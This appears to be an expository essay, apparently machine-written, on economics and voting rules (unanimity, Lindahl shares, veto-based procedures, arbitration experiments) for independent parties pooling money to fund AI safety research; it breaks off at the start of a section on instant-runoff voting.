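# Decision rules for jointly funding AI safety research among independent parties

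## Paying for a shared good when nobody is in charge

AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing accidents, helping people do harm or escaping human control. AI companies do a good deal of it, several governments run institutes for it, and charitable foundations pay academics and non-profits to do more. Each of these organisations can use the others' findings, so they have a reason to pool their money and spend it jointly. A few joint funds for AI safety already exist.

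A funding pool needs a rule for deciding where the money goes. Inside a country, a government can raise money through taxes and decide in a legislature how to spend it. Rival companies, sovereign states and private foundations have no shared government to do this. Two fields of theory bear on what they can do instead. Public economics deals with paying for things that everyone shares, and social choice theory studies how a group can turn differing preferences into one decision.

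A *party* is any independent organisation or state that might contribute, and a *member* is a party that has joined. The *pool* is the sum of the members' contributions, and a member's *share* is its contribution as a fraction of the pool. A *distribution* is a division of the pool among research programmes.

### Why each party pays too little

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can exclude people. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a global example of each of the four combinations. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good because burning the oil uses it up and its owners can keep others out. Ocean fish can also be used up, but nobody can keep all the boats away. A satellite network is a club good because it can serve any number of subscribers and turn away those who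 don't pay. A stable climate is a public good because everyone benefits, whether or not they paid, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's.

Safety research is a shared good, like the climate, when its results are published. If one laboratory finds a way to detect that a model is hiding its capabilities and posts the method online, a competitor can use it immediately and for free, and the first laboratory can still use it too. A company can also keep such a finding private, which prevents others from using it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the inputs to this research, by contrast, are scarce, and that whoever holds the computing power, research funding and specialised staff can keep them from others.

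Suppose that three identical laboratories each gain 8√G million dollars from G million dollars of published research, whoever pays for it. The next dollar of research is worth 4/√G dollars to each of them. A laboratory considering only its own gain stops funding research when that value falls to one dollar, at G = 16. The next dollar is worth 12/√G dollars to the three together, so they should continue to G = 144, nine times as much. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that, in general, a group should keep spending on a public good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost.

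The three laboratories spend 16 in total, not 16 each, however they split the bill. Once one of them has spent 16, a further dollar is worth less than a dollar to each of the other two, so they spend nothing. If the first spends only 10, the others add 6 between them. When one party gives an extra dollar, the others give a dollar less. This is *free riding*, which means enjoying the public good while leaving others to pay for it. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party would gain by changing its own contribution while the others keep theirs. According to *Funding Public Projects* (2020), a paper on voluntary contributions to shared projects, the classic literature on private provision of public goods studies equilibria of this kind.

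Some research still gets done, because the laboratory that pays the 16 gains 32 from it. Blomquist and colleagues use Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide the good whatever the others do. They suggest that great powers might behave this way over AI safety, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly suit themselves. The rest of the world would benefit too, but the effort would be smaller and designed by someone else.

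A second gap arises because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many harms from AI fall on people outside the company that built the system, and companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Even if every AI company joined a pool and the pool kept spending for as long as its members together benefited, it would spend too little, because it would not count the victims' losses. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a government-run liability and insurance scheme to address this. Trout argues that once developers bear the cost of accidents, only they need to coordinate on paying for research, rather than countless potential victims. Without such a scheme, a government or foundation is the pool member most likely to represent outsiders.

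Nobody has measured well how large the shortfall is in practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. Their opinion is consistent with the theory that there is a shortfall, but it doesn't establish how much spending would be right.

### Research that pays for itself

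The public-good argument applies to only part of AI safety research, because some safety work improves a product and companies will pay for it out of self-interest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of hallucination, in which language models present invented claims as fact. Unreliability deters customers from high-stakes uses, so a firm that solved the problem would win business from its rivals. Research on rare catastrophes offers no such reward. The paper predicts that exploratory work will be the most undersupplied, because the costs come first and competitors gain much of the benefit.

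Companies' published research fits this picture fairly well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Thirty-one dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training. The best-known technique in this area, reinforcement learning from human feedback, began as a safety method and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. Two papers were about systems that are safe by design, for example through formal proofs, and none were about the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. The count excludes unpublished research and anything after July 2024, so the present balance may differ. To allow for unpublished research, Delaney and colleagues also looked at incentives, and they concluded that safety by design and multi-agent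 safety might progress slowly without outside money.

Companies also have reasons to keep results private. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and publishing the details of a defence can help people trying to break it. The worry is greater between states. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write that a government might fear that joint research would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to plant a backdoor. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on infrastructure and evaluations. Testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon, for example, involves knowledge that no government wants to share.

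Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, are more hopeful. They describe sharing much of what safety research finds as an area of mutual interest with "little to no competitive cost", and compare it to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, so the two views differ mainly over how much research that exception covers. Blomquist and colleagues consider incident-response protocols and tools for detecting harmful output safe to share, but not technical alignment research (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend).

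A pooled fund does the most good when it pays for research that no member would have funded on its own, but its members will be tempted to steer the money towards work that helps their own products.

### Three decisions and no authority

A group that wants to fund research together has to decide who joins, how much each member pays and what to fund. A state usually settles the first two by law, leaving only the third to debate. Independent parties have to settle all three, and each answer depends on the others. If the pool won't fund a foundation's favourite programme, for example, the foundation may pay less or refuse to join.

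Who needs to join depends partly on the kind of good. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that grow with total effort from "weakest-link" goods, such as disease control, which depend on the weakest participant, and "best-shot" goods, where one breakthrough serves everyone. A weakest-link good requires nearly everybody, while a few rich members may be enough for a best-shot good if they concentrate their money. Members can also contribute things other than money. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched an international AI Safety Project based on scientific collaborations such as CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, and thought it might struggle to get access to the leading AI models. A company that held those models would be worth including even if it paid little.

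Experts agree more than one might expect on what research to fund. The Singapore Consensus drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. But a list of priorities in seven policy areas doesn't determine how to divide the money. People who agree that two things are urgent can still disagree about which should get the next ten million dollars.

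Without a central authority, a group cannot tax its members to fund research. Under Trout's plan, developers would choose which safety projects to support, and the government would top up their contributions according to a formula, using insurance revenue it had collected. A group without a government has no such revenue, so it can spend only what people volunteer to contribute.

Independent parties with no authority above them also have nobody to enforce their agreements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free riding and the inability to make credible commitments as reasons why parties fail to adopt safety measures that they all favour. A country may sign an agreement and secretly continue what it prohibits. Policies can also end when the government changes, as happened to the 2023 American executive order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details. The problem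 is milder among companies in one country, which can sign a contract and sue a member that fails to pay, although no court will make a company sign.

The third thing lost is an arbiter. Suppose a member proposes spending pooled money on a technique that would also improve its own chatbot. Someone has to decide whether this is safety research or what critics call "safety-washing", describing capability work as safety work. Members can appoint an arbiter only by agreement, and a member that dislikes the ruling can leave.

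### Four tests for a rule

A rule for spending the pool should not miss a chance to make one party better off without making another worse off. A distribution is *Pareto efficient* when no such chance remains. This is a weak standard, since a distribution can meet it while giving one party nothing it wants.

A rule is *strategyproof* when no party gains by misreporting its preferences. Many natural rules fail this test, including one that averages the members' ideal divisions of the pool. Suppose one of three members wants half the money to go to evaluations and the other two want none to. If the first member is honest, evaluations get a sixth of the pool. If it claims to want all the money to go to evaluations, they get a third, which is closer to the half it wants. Nobody outside an organisation can check what its research directors really think, so members will exaggerate if the rule rewards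 it.

The other two tests are needed because parties are free to refuse. A party is *willing to join* if it does at least as well inside the group as it would by staying out. Its *outside option* is what it gets by staying out or leaving later, which depends on what the others do. If they keep pooling their funds, the outsider can read their papers for free, so a better pool makes staying out more attractive. If the pool collapses without it, the party gets the *default*, which is whatever happens when there is no joint decision.

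A member is *willing to stay* if the comparison still favours membership later. By then the pool has spent the early contributions and published the first results, and the member's favourite programme may have finished or failed. Members may therefore join under a rule and leave in the third year.

### Three parties and four programmes

One small case is enough to compare the rules. Three parties, A, B and C, can contribute 60, 30 and 10 million dollars. They might be a large AI company, a government and a foundation, though nothing depends on it. Four programmes compete for the 100 million:

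- interpretability (I), which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings;
- evaluations (E), which test what a model can do and tends to do;
- oversight (O), which develops ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check;
- formal verification (F), which seeks mathematical proof that a system meets its specification.

Each party ranks the four programmes and approves of its top two. Its payoff is the total money, in millions, that those two receive, no matter who paid.

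| Party | Contribution | Ranking, best first | Approves of | Default spending | Default payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | I, E, O, F | I and E | 60 to I | 60 |
| B | 30 | O, E, F, I | O and E | 30 to O | 30 |
| C | 10 | F, O, E, I | F and O | 10 to F | 40 |

In the default, each party funds its own favourite alone. A gets a payoff of 60 and B gets 30, each entirely from its own money. C gets 40, with 10 from its own money and 30 from B's, because B funds oversight and C approves of it. C could keep its 10 million and still have a payoff of 30. The payoffs do not subtract what a party has paid, so C would also have the 10 million it saved.

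Evaluations get nothing, although A and B both approve of them, because A prefers interpretability, B prefers oversight, and neither has any reason, acting alone, to fund its second choice. If A moved its 60 million from interpretability to evaluations and C moved its 10 million from verification to oversight, evaluations would receive 60 million and oversight 40 million. A's payoff would stay at 60 and C's at 40, while B's would rise from 30 to 100. The default is therefore not Pareto efficient.

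The improvement is harder to reach than it looks because only B's payoff can rise without lowering another party's, and that requires A and C to fund their second choices. A and C approve of opposite halves of the list, so every dollar counts for exactly one of them and their payoffs always add up to 100. Raising A's payoff above 60 would therefore reduce C's below its default of 40. The payoff counts a party's top two programmes equally, but A ranks interpretability first and may well want something in return for giving it up.

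The payoffs are also measured in dollars, but the parties care about discoveries. If a proof technique needs 50 million dollars before it yields anything, the 10 million that C spends on verification may buy nothing.

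## When every party must agree

Moving the money to evaluations and oversight would raise B's payoff from 30 to 100 and leave A's and C's unchanged. Many other changes would make A or C worse off, and a group can protect them by adopting unanimity. Under this rule every member has an *absolute veto*, the right to block any decision as often as it likes. If anyone objects, the default stands, so no vote can leave a member with a lower payoff than it had when each party funded its own favourite alone.

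Independent parties need unanimity to form a pool, since each decides for itself whether to sign. They don't need it for every later grant, because the charter they sign can let a majority or a director choose the research. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes individual unanimity, under which any number of people who agree may go ahead, from collective unanimity, under which the whole body must authorise an action. Forming a pool takes only individual unanimity, because three laboratories can start one without asking a fourth. If each member can veto grants, the pool requires collective unanimity among those who joined.

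### Consent as proof of value

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the classic case for unanimity in 1896. He wanted parliaments to vote on each expense together with the taxes that would pay for it. Wicksell argued, as Thomas (2023) recounts in *Knut Wicksell*, that if a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the bill will leave everyone better off, so everyone can vote for it. He took a failure to find such a division as the only possible proof that the project isn't worth the money.

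Suppose a project costs 30 million dollars and is worth 20 million to one party, 12 million to another and 4 million to a third. If they split the bill equally, the third party would pay 10 million for something worth 4 million to it, so it refuses. If they pay 17, 10 and 3 million, all three gain. If the project were worth only 28 million in total, no division of the bill would satisfy everyone.

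Wicksell also thought this was fair, because in a market nobody has to pay more for a thing than they believe it is worth. According to Thomas, Wicksell expected the state to do more under his rule, since people would stop opposing useful institutions once they knew they couldn't be charged more than they had accepted. But he listed obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of injustice, and he was willing to settle for approximate unanimity. In Ikeda and Suginohara's Japanese translation of his essay, he also makes an exception for spending that the state already owes to third parties. A research pool would need the same exception, so that one member couldn't cancel the second year's payment on a three-year contract with a university.

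Another Swedish economist, Erik Lindahl, proposed in 1919 that each party pay its own percentage of every dollar spent, with the percentages set so that all parties want the same total. Suppose that G million dollars of research is worth 16√G million dollars to a high-value party and 8√G million to a low-value party. The next dollar is worth 8/√G to the first and 4/√G to the second, or 12/√G combined, so together they should spend 144 million, the point at which the next dollar is worth exactly one dollar to them combined. If each pays half of every dollar, the high-value party wants to spend 256 million and the low-value party only 64 million. If the high-value party pays two thirds and the low-value party one third, both want 144 million. They then pay 96 and 48 million respectively, and each party's net gain equals its payment.

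Lindahl's shares are not strategyproof, because the low-value party can do better by lying. If it claims to gain only 4√G, total funding is 100 million and its share is one fifth. It then pays 20 million for research that is really worth 80 million to it, which leaves it 60 million ahead instead of the 48 million it would gain by telling the truth.

The low-value party may also refuse the honest shares. Without an agreement, the high-value party would spend 64 million by itself, and the low-value party would get a benefit of 64 million without paying, which is more than the 48 million it nets under Lindahl's division. The two can still find terms that suit both. If the low-value party pays 24 million and the high-value party pays 120 million, each nets 72 million, compared with 64 million without an agreement. Any payment between 16 and 32 million from the low-value party toward the same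 total leaves neither party worse off than having no agreement. This supports Wicksell's claim that an acceptable division exists, but the parties still have a range to bargain over.

### The cost of losing a vote and the cost of agreeing

Haggling takes time and can fail. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock treated the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between two costs. They called the harm a person expects from other people's actions *external costs*, and the costs of taking part in an organised activity *decision-making costs*. They argued that a tax someone pays unwillingly for a service to others is an external cost, just as factory soot on that person's laundry is.

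In a group of N members, let K be the number who must agree before the group acts. As K rises, each member expects fewer decisions that hurt it, and at K = N it expects none because it can block them all. But the more people must agree, the longer they bargain. The best K minimizes the total of the expected harm and the time and effort spent bargaining. If bargaining took no time or effort, the best rule would be unanimity. At the other extreme, Buchanan and Tullock observed that letting one person decide for everyone takes the least time and effort, though it exposes the others to whatever that person chooses.

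In the worked example, suppose the three parties had one vote each and decided by majority. B and C both approve of oversight, so they could put the entire 100 million into it. A's payoff would fall from 60 to zero, although A had contributed most of the money. A would accept long negotiations to avoid that loss. For a grant of 200,000 dollars, however, the staff time spent persuading the last member could easily cost more than an occasional bad award. A pool could reasonably keep unanimity for changes to its purpose and budget and use a smaller K for individual grants.

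Buchanan and Tullock held a similar view. *Quotation of the Day 2211* (2017), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, notes that they never proposed unanimity for routine political decisions. Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that a government that needed everyone's agreement for every action would do very little. But their theory was mainly about states, where someone who loses a vote still owes the tax. In a voluntary pool, a party that loses a vote can take its money elsewhere, which may hurt the winners too.

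### Holding out in the worked example

Suppose A, B and C must now agree unanimously on how to divide the 100 million. Since the payoffs of A and C always add up to 100, their vetoes keep A's payoff at 60 and C's at 40. Interpretability and evaluations must therefore get 60 million between them, and oversight and verification 40 million. Within those limits, the efficient choice is still 60 million for evaluations and 40 million for oversight.

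B gets the whole gain of 70, while A and C get nothing for giving up their first choices. Either can *hold out*, which means withholding consent until B offers a *side payment* (something of value on top of the agreed distribution). B might add 4 million dollars of new money, 2 million for interpretability and 2 million for verification. The payoffs would then be 62 for A, 100 for B and 42 for C. The extra money has to come from outside the original pool, because inside it A can gain only what C loses.

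A and C may well ask for more than that. Suppose B would pay at most 10 million dollars for its gain. A and C each know that the deal fails without their consent, and each demands 6 million. B could have met either demand alone, but it won't pay 12 million for something worth 10 million to it, so the parties fall back on the default. C contributes a tenth of the pool and A contributes six tenths, but their vetoes are equally strong. Every further member with a veto could make its own demand.

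They could also settle by leaving more money where it was. If A insists on keeping 40 million in interpretability and C insists on keeping 10 million in verification, evaluations get 20 million and oversight gets 30 million. A and C stay at 60 and 40, and B's payoff is 50. Nobody is worse off than under the default, but B gains only 20 of the 70 points it could have gained. Insisting doesn't raise A's or C's payoff, and their only reason to do it is that they rank interpretability and verification first.

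Wicksell's inference is unreliable in these circumstances. A vote may fail because the research wasn't worth its cost, or because one member valued it so highly that the others demanded too much for their agreement.

### Private valuations in larger groups

B could resist excessive demands more easily if everyone knew what the research was worth to everyone else. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied groups that must agree unanimously to a proposal when only each member knows how much it would itself gain or lose. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance of approving a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. This contrasts with the "Coase theorem", which economists often cite for the idea that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome. In one of their examples, the chance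 falls to zero even though everybody knows that approval is efficient.

Suppose a project costs 1 million dollars per member. Each member independently has a one-half chance of valuing it at 3 million and otherwise values it at nothing, and only that member knows which. The average value is 1.5 million per member, so in a large group the project is almost certainly worth funding.

Three members can get honest answers from each other by agreeing to go ahead if at least two of them say they would benefit, and to split the 3 million cost among those who say so. A member that would benefit gains 1.25 million on average by admitting it, but only 0.75 million by denying it and hoping the other two pay. Admitting it is better because one member's answer often decides whether the project happens.

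In a larger group, one member's answer rarely changes whether the project is funded. A member that would gain 3 million can say it would gain nothing, and its veto then protects it from paying. To keep it honest, the group can charge it at most 3 million times the amount by which its honest answer raises the chance of funding. As that amount shrinks, the group can collect less from each member. With nine members, the project is worth more than its cost in about 75 per cent of cases, but no bargaining procedure could fund it in more than 37 per cent. With 101 members, the project is almost always worth funding, but the best procedure would fund it in only about one case in a thousand.

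This collapse depends on several conditions, besides the veto and the secrecy:

- One member's valuation gives no clue to another's. If valuations are related, a group can in theory design payments that compare the members' answers and make lying unprofitable. AI safety researchers read many of the same papers, so their employers' valuations are probably related to some extent, although the payments such schemes require could be large.
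- The members have to cover the whole cost. A government or donor from outside the group could fill the gap.
- Members that refuse to pay benefit anyway. If the group can shut them out of the results, they have a reason to admit what the results are worth.
- The cost grows with the group. In the calculation above, nine members face a bill of 9 million dollars and 101 members face one of 101 million.

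The last of these matters most for research. A method for detecting deception in a model costs the same to develop however many organisations want it. If the cost in the calculation stays at 9 million while membership rises from 9 to 101, the best possible chance of funding rises from 37 to about 83 per cent. A growing pool therefore need not become deadlocked if it keeps funding the same programme. Deadlock is more likely if every new member expects the pool to take on a new programme, because the cost then grows as fast as the membership.

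### Voting no without a veto

Members may also disagree because they have different information. A company might doubt a research programme because of its own unpublished experiment. Under ordinary unanimity it can only consent, which hides the doubt, or block the programme, which may be an overreaction. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) compares unanimity with a rule that lets each member vote yes, no or veto. The group adopts a proposal if enough members vote yes (a majority, in the simplest version) and nobody uses the veto.

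In the model, a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and each member has a private piece of evidence that is more often right than wrong. Most members want to adopt the proposal if it is good and reject it if it is bad. Any member may instead have a private reason to oppose it whatever its merits, and such a member vetoes it under both rules. The two rules can therefore give different results only when everyone shares the same goal.

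Suppose three members share a goal, and each has evidence that is right two times out of three. They should adopt the proposal when at least two have favourable evidence. Under unanimity, a member with unfavourable evidence reasons that its vote matters only if the other two consent. If they do, they probably have favourable evidence, which outweighs its own. It therefore sometimes consents despite its doubts and sometimes blocks, and the others can't tell how many members had doubts. With the third option, it votes no, and the members can tell from the vote count how many had favourable evidence.

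In this example, the group chooses correctly about 65 per cent of the time under unanimity and 74 per cent under majority rule with a veto. Bouton and colleagues report these as success rates of about 88 and 100 per cent, because 74 per cent is the best that three such pieces of evidence allow. They also show that, in their main model, no member would have reason to object to the change of rule, even after seeing its own evidence, as long as members use the "no" option to report their doubts. If members instead used the new rule exactly as they used unanimity, nothing would improve.

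In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2017) tested the prediction with 864 students at the University of Bonn. In each round a computer secretly picked a red jar or a blue jar. Seventy per cent of the balls in each jar matched its colour. Each member of a group of nine saw one ball and then voted. Members each earned 100 tokens if the group named the right jar and 10 if it didn't. Under every rule except simple majority, a single member could block a decision for blue. The experiment ran for 48 sessions of 50 rounds each, divided among four voting rules and two mixtures of balls.

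| Rule | Wrong decisions, 70 per cent of balls match the jar | Wrong decisions, one red ball is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Majority with a veto, relabelled | 36.3% | 15.7% |

These figures come from the second half of the rounds, after the students had time to learn. With the 70 per cent jars, groups using unanimity made three times as many mistakes as groups using majority rule with a veto, mostly by rejecting blue when the jar was blue. Under unanimity, students who saw a red ball blocked the decision 47 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the theory predicts. When there was a separate veto button, 94.5 per cent of students who saw a red ball cast an ordinary vote for red, and hardly anyone used the veto.

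The advantage disappeared when a single piece of unfavourable evidence was nearly conclusive. In the other mixture, 99 per cent of the balls in the blue jar were blue, so one red ball almost proved that the jar was red. Blocking was then the right response, and the small difference between unanimity and majority rule with a veto was not statistically significant. A safety pool might face a similar situation if one member had strong evidence that a proposed experiment was dangerous.

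The button labels also affected the results. In the relabelled version the buttons were "blue", "abstain" and "red", and a vote for red blocked the decision. The rule was logically identical, but with the 70 per cent jars it did no better than unanimity, partly because some students who saw a red ball pressed "red" and so blocked blue. Bouton and colleagues doubt that experienced diplomats would make this mistake. A pool whose members send different people to each meeting might still be wise to label the blocking option "veto".

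The United Nations Security Council's charter required the five permanent members to concur, but in practice the Council moved to a rule that let them abstain without vetoing. A resolution now needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five. Of the 1,068 resolutions adopted between 1946 and 1997, 300 passed without the explicit support of all five. The great powers had refused to join without a veto, and according to the sources that Bouton and colleagues cite, the option to abstain made the Council better able to act. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule from everything else that changed in those years.

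If members have the same aims and can talk freely and honestly before they vote, they can share their evidence, and the choice between the two rules matters much less. Companies with trade secrets and governments with classified information often can't share theirs, but they can vote no to register a doubt without explaining it.

The third option would do little for A, B and C in this example, because they disagree about what they want. A's preference for interpretability isn't evidence that C lacks, and C can still veto until B pays. The option would help them with a factual question that they all want to get right, such as whether a proof technique can produce anything useful for less than 50 million dollars. To weaken a hold-out, they would have to limit the veto itself, for example with a budgeted veto, which lets a member strike out only a fixed number of options.

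## Eliminating options by veto, one party at a time

In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed *voting by veto*, which gives each member one strike instead of an unlimited right to block. According to Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, he wanted a way to choose a public good that protected individuals from unfair treatment. Sauermann, in *An Experimental Study of Voting by Veto*, describes the steps:

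1. Each of the n members proposes one option.
2. The group adds the status quo to the list, which makes n + 1 options.
3. A random draw puts the members in order.
4. Each member in turn strikes one option from those that are left.

After n strikes, one option remains and the group adopts it.

Each member has one strike, which it can use to rule out its worst option if nobody else already has. After that, it cannot block anything else. Under unanimity, a member can hold out for payment by threatening to block any change. Here, any other member can remove that threat by striking the status quo, but this also means that no member is guaranteed an outcome at least as good as the status quo. A strike gives less protection in a large group, because it rules out only one option in a long list.

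### Why members moderate their proposals

Suppose three laboratories, X, Y and Z, have 12 million dollars to divide among their own projects. Under the status quo each would get only 1 million. They make these proposals:

| Option | X gets | Y gets | Z gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's proposal | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Y's proposal | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Z's proposal | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Status quo | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each laboratory strikes the option that pays it least, the first two strikes always remove X's greedy proposal and the status quo. The last laboratory to strike then chooses between Y's and Z's proposals. Y and Z each keep their own, and X keeps Y's because it pays X 3 million instead of 2 million. Y's proposal therefore survives in four of the six possible orders, and Z's in the other two.

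Z can do better by asking for less. If it offers X 4 million and keeps 6 million, X will prefer Z's proposal to Y's. Z's proposal will then survive in four of the six orders, which raises Z's average payment from about 4.7 million to 5 million. Y can respond with a better offer of its own. Sauermann lists the pressure these competing offers create towards equal payments among the procedure's theoretical attractions.

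The pressure is weak with only two members. The member that goes first can strike the other's proposal, leaving a choice between its own proposal and the status quo. Its proposal then needs to offer the other member only slightly more than the status quo to win. In laboratory experiments with a similar dividing game, larger groups chose more equal divisions than smaller ones, though some committees departed from the theory.

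### Four programmes and three strikes

A, B and C have four programmes to choose from, which is the right number for three members because each strikes one and one is left. Suppose that programme receives the whole 100 million. A *sincere* member strikes the remaining programme it ranks lowest. If all three are sincere and act in the order A, B, C, then A strikes verification, B strikes interpretability and C strikes evaluations, leaving oversight.

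Oversight also survives in four of the other five orders. The exception is C, B, A, where C strikes interpretability, so B can strike verification. A then strikes oversight, which leaves evaluations as the winner.

Both results are Pareto efficient, but each leaves one party with nothing it approves of. A's payoff is 0 if oversight wins, and C's is 0 if evaluations win, while the other two parties get 100 each. With a random order, A's average payoff is about 17, compared with 60 under the default. A can strike verification, but it doesn't approve of oversight either. A would have good reason to stay out of such a pool, or to leave after losing.

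The parties can avoid some of this by voting on distributions instead of single programmes, with the default as the status quo. Suppose A proposes spending everything on evaluations, C proposes spending everything on oversight, and B proposes 60 million for evaluations and 40 million for oversight. A strikes C's proposal, C strikes A's, and B strikes the default, under which its payoff is only 30. B's proposal survives whatever order they veto in, with payoffs of 60 for A, 100 for B and 40 for C. Under unanimity, A and C could have held up this same improvement by demanding payment for their consent.

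But B ranks oversight first, so it might instead propose 10 million for evaluations and 90 million for oversight. A would still use its strike on C's proposal, which is even worse for A, and B's would survive. A's payoff would be 10, whereas under unanimity it could have insisted on its 60.

### Striking with foresight

Members that know each other's rankings can do better than strike sincerely. In the order A, B, C, C strikes last and will remove interpretability, its lowest-ranked option, if it is still on the list. B also ranks interpretability last, but it can foresee C's strike and remove verification instead. A can foresee both strikes, so its own strike decides between evaluations and oversight. A strikes oversight, and evaluations survive.

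The same reasoning works for any order. We strike the last party's lowest-ranked option, then the lowest-ranked remaining option of the party before it, and so on back to the first party. This is sincere elimination in reverse order. The table lists the strikes in the order the parties make them.

| Order | Sincere strikes | Survivor | Foresighted strikes | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | F, I, E | O | O, F, I | E |
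| A, C, B | F, I, E | O | F, E, I | O |
| B, A, C | I, F, E | O | E, F, I | O |
| B, C, A | I, E, F | O | E, I, F | O |
| C, A, B | I, F, E | O | E, F, I | O |
| C, B, A | I, F, O | E | E, I, F | O |

Foresight changes which order favours evaluations, but not the odds. A random draw is as likely to produce an order as its reverse, so oversight wins five times out of six whether everyone is sincere or everyone looks ahead.

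A group that mixes strategic and sincere members can fund an option that a strategic member ranks last. Suppose the parties strike in the order A, B, C, and A looks ahead. A strikes oversight, expecting B to strike verification. But B is sincere and strikes interpretability. C must then choose between evaluations and verification, and strikes evaluations. All the money goes to verification, which A ranks last. The guarantee against the worst option holds only for a member that strikes that option, and a member that looks ahead may be tempted to strike a different one.

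### What people do in experiments

*Sophisticated voting under the sequential voting by veto* (Yuval, 2002) reports the first experiments on strategic play under Mueller's procedure. In groups of three, a model in which everyone looks ahead predicted the strikes better than the sincere model, but in groups of five the sincere model did better. Players also learned as the experiment went on. Group size probably mattered because the first of five players has to work out four other people's strikes. Members of a small pool are therefore likely to look ahead, while members of a larger one may strike more sincerely.

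The most detailed evidence on strategic vetoes comes from arbitration, in which two parties to a dispute, such as a union and an employer, have to agree on a person to settle it. Many agencies use a procedure called *veto-rank*. They send both sides the same list with an odd number of names. If there are five names, each side secretly strikes two and ranks the other three, and the agency appoints the unstruck candidate with the best combined rank.

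If both sides are honest, veto-rank picks a Pareto efficient winner that is among the top three for both. But if both sides know that a candidate is unqualified, neither wants to use a strike on them. Suppose the two sides agree that candidates c, d and e are third, fourth and fifth best, and disagree only about which of a and b is best. If the other side honestly strikes d and e, a side that prefers a can strike b and get its favourite. If both sides try this, they strike a and b between them, and c wins, although both sides prefer a and b to c.

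De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight proved in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014) that no procedure in which both sides choose simultaneously can rule out such failures in equilibrium. They proposed *shortlisting* instead. One side names three of the five candidates, and the other side picks one of the three. This is equivalent to the first side striking two candidates and the second side then striking two more. The first side's best plan is to list its favourite among the other side's top three, together with the other side's bottom two.

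They tested both procedures on 158 undergraduates at New York University, 70 using veto-rank and 88 using shortlisting. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired the students with new partners, and each pair chose one of five options, worth between nothing and one dollar to each player. The rankings changed every ten rounds. In the table, an outcome is bad if it is not Pareto efficient or gives a player their fourth or fifth choice.

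| The two players' rankings | Honest players, veto-rank | Bad outcomes, veto-rank | Bad outcomes, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposite | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Differ only over the top two | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Different favourites, same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed, different second choices | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Most players under veto-rank were dishonest, except when the two players' rankings were exactly opposite, in which case half were honest. Depending on the rankings, between 28 and 69 per cent of the dishonest players chose a strategy that would have been a best reply to an honest opponent. Shortlisting produced fewer bad outcomes than veto-rank for every set of rankings, but the difference was not statistically significant when the players had the same second choice.

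Practice did not improve outcomes under veto-rank. When students faced partly opposed rankings in the first ten rounds, 19 per cent of games had bad outcomes, compared with 24 per cent when they faced them in the last ten. Under shortlisting the figures were 16 and 6 per cent. De Clippel and colleagues had expected this, because experienced players can still fail to coordinate under veto-rank but should reach a good outcome under shortlisting.

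They also looked at real arbitration cases in New Jersey from 1985 to 1996. In 249 instances, an employer ranked the same two arbitrators in two different cases, and neither arbitrator served in either case or in the time between. The employers reversed their ranking about a third of the time. Since they had no new experience of either arbitrator, the reversals suggest that they were ranking strategically, though an employer might also have wanted different skills for a different dispute.

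In the laboratory experiments, taking turns to veto options worked better than vetoing simultaneously when two parties knew each other's preferences. A research pool usually has more members, and they may know little about each other's preferences, which makes it harder to anticipate later vetoes.

### Eliminating the least popular option

Another way to shorten a list is to remove the option with the least support. In *instant-runoff voting*, each voter ranks the options and the count begins with first choices. The option with the fewest votes drops out, and the ballots of those who chose it move to their next choices. This continues until one option has a majority.

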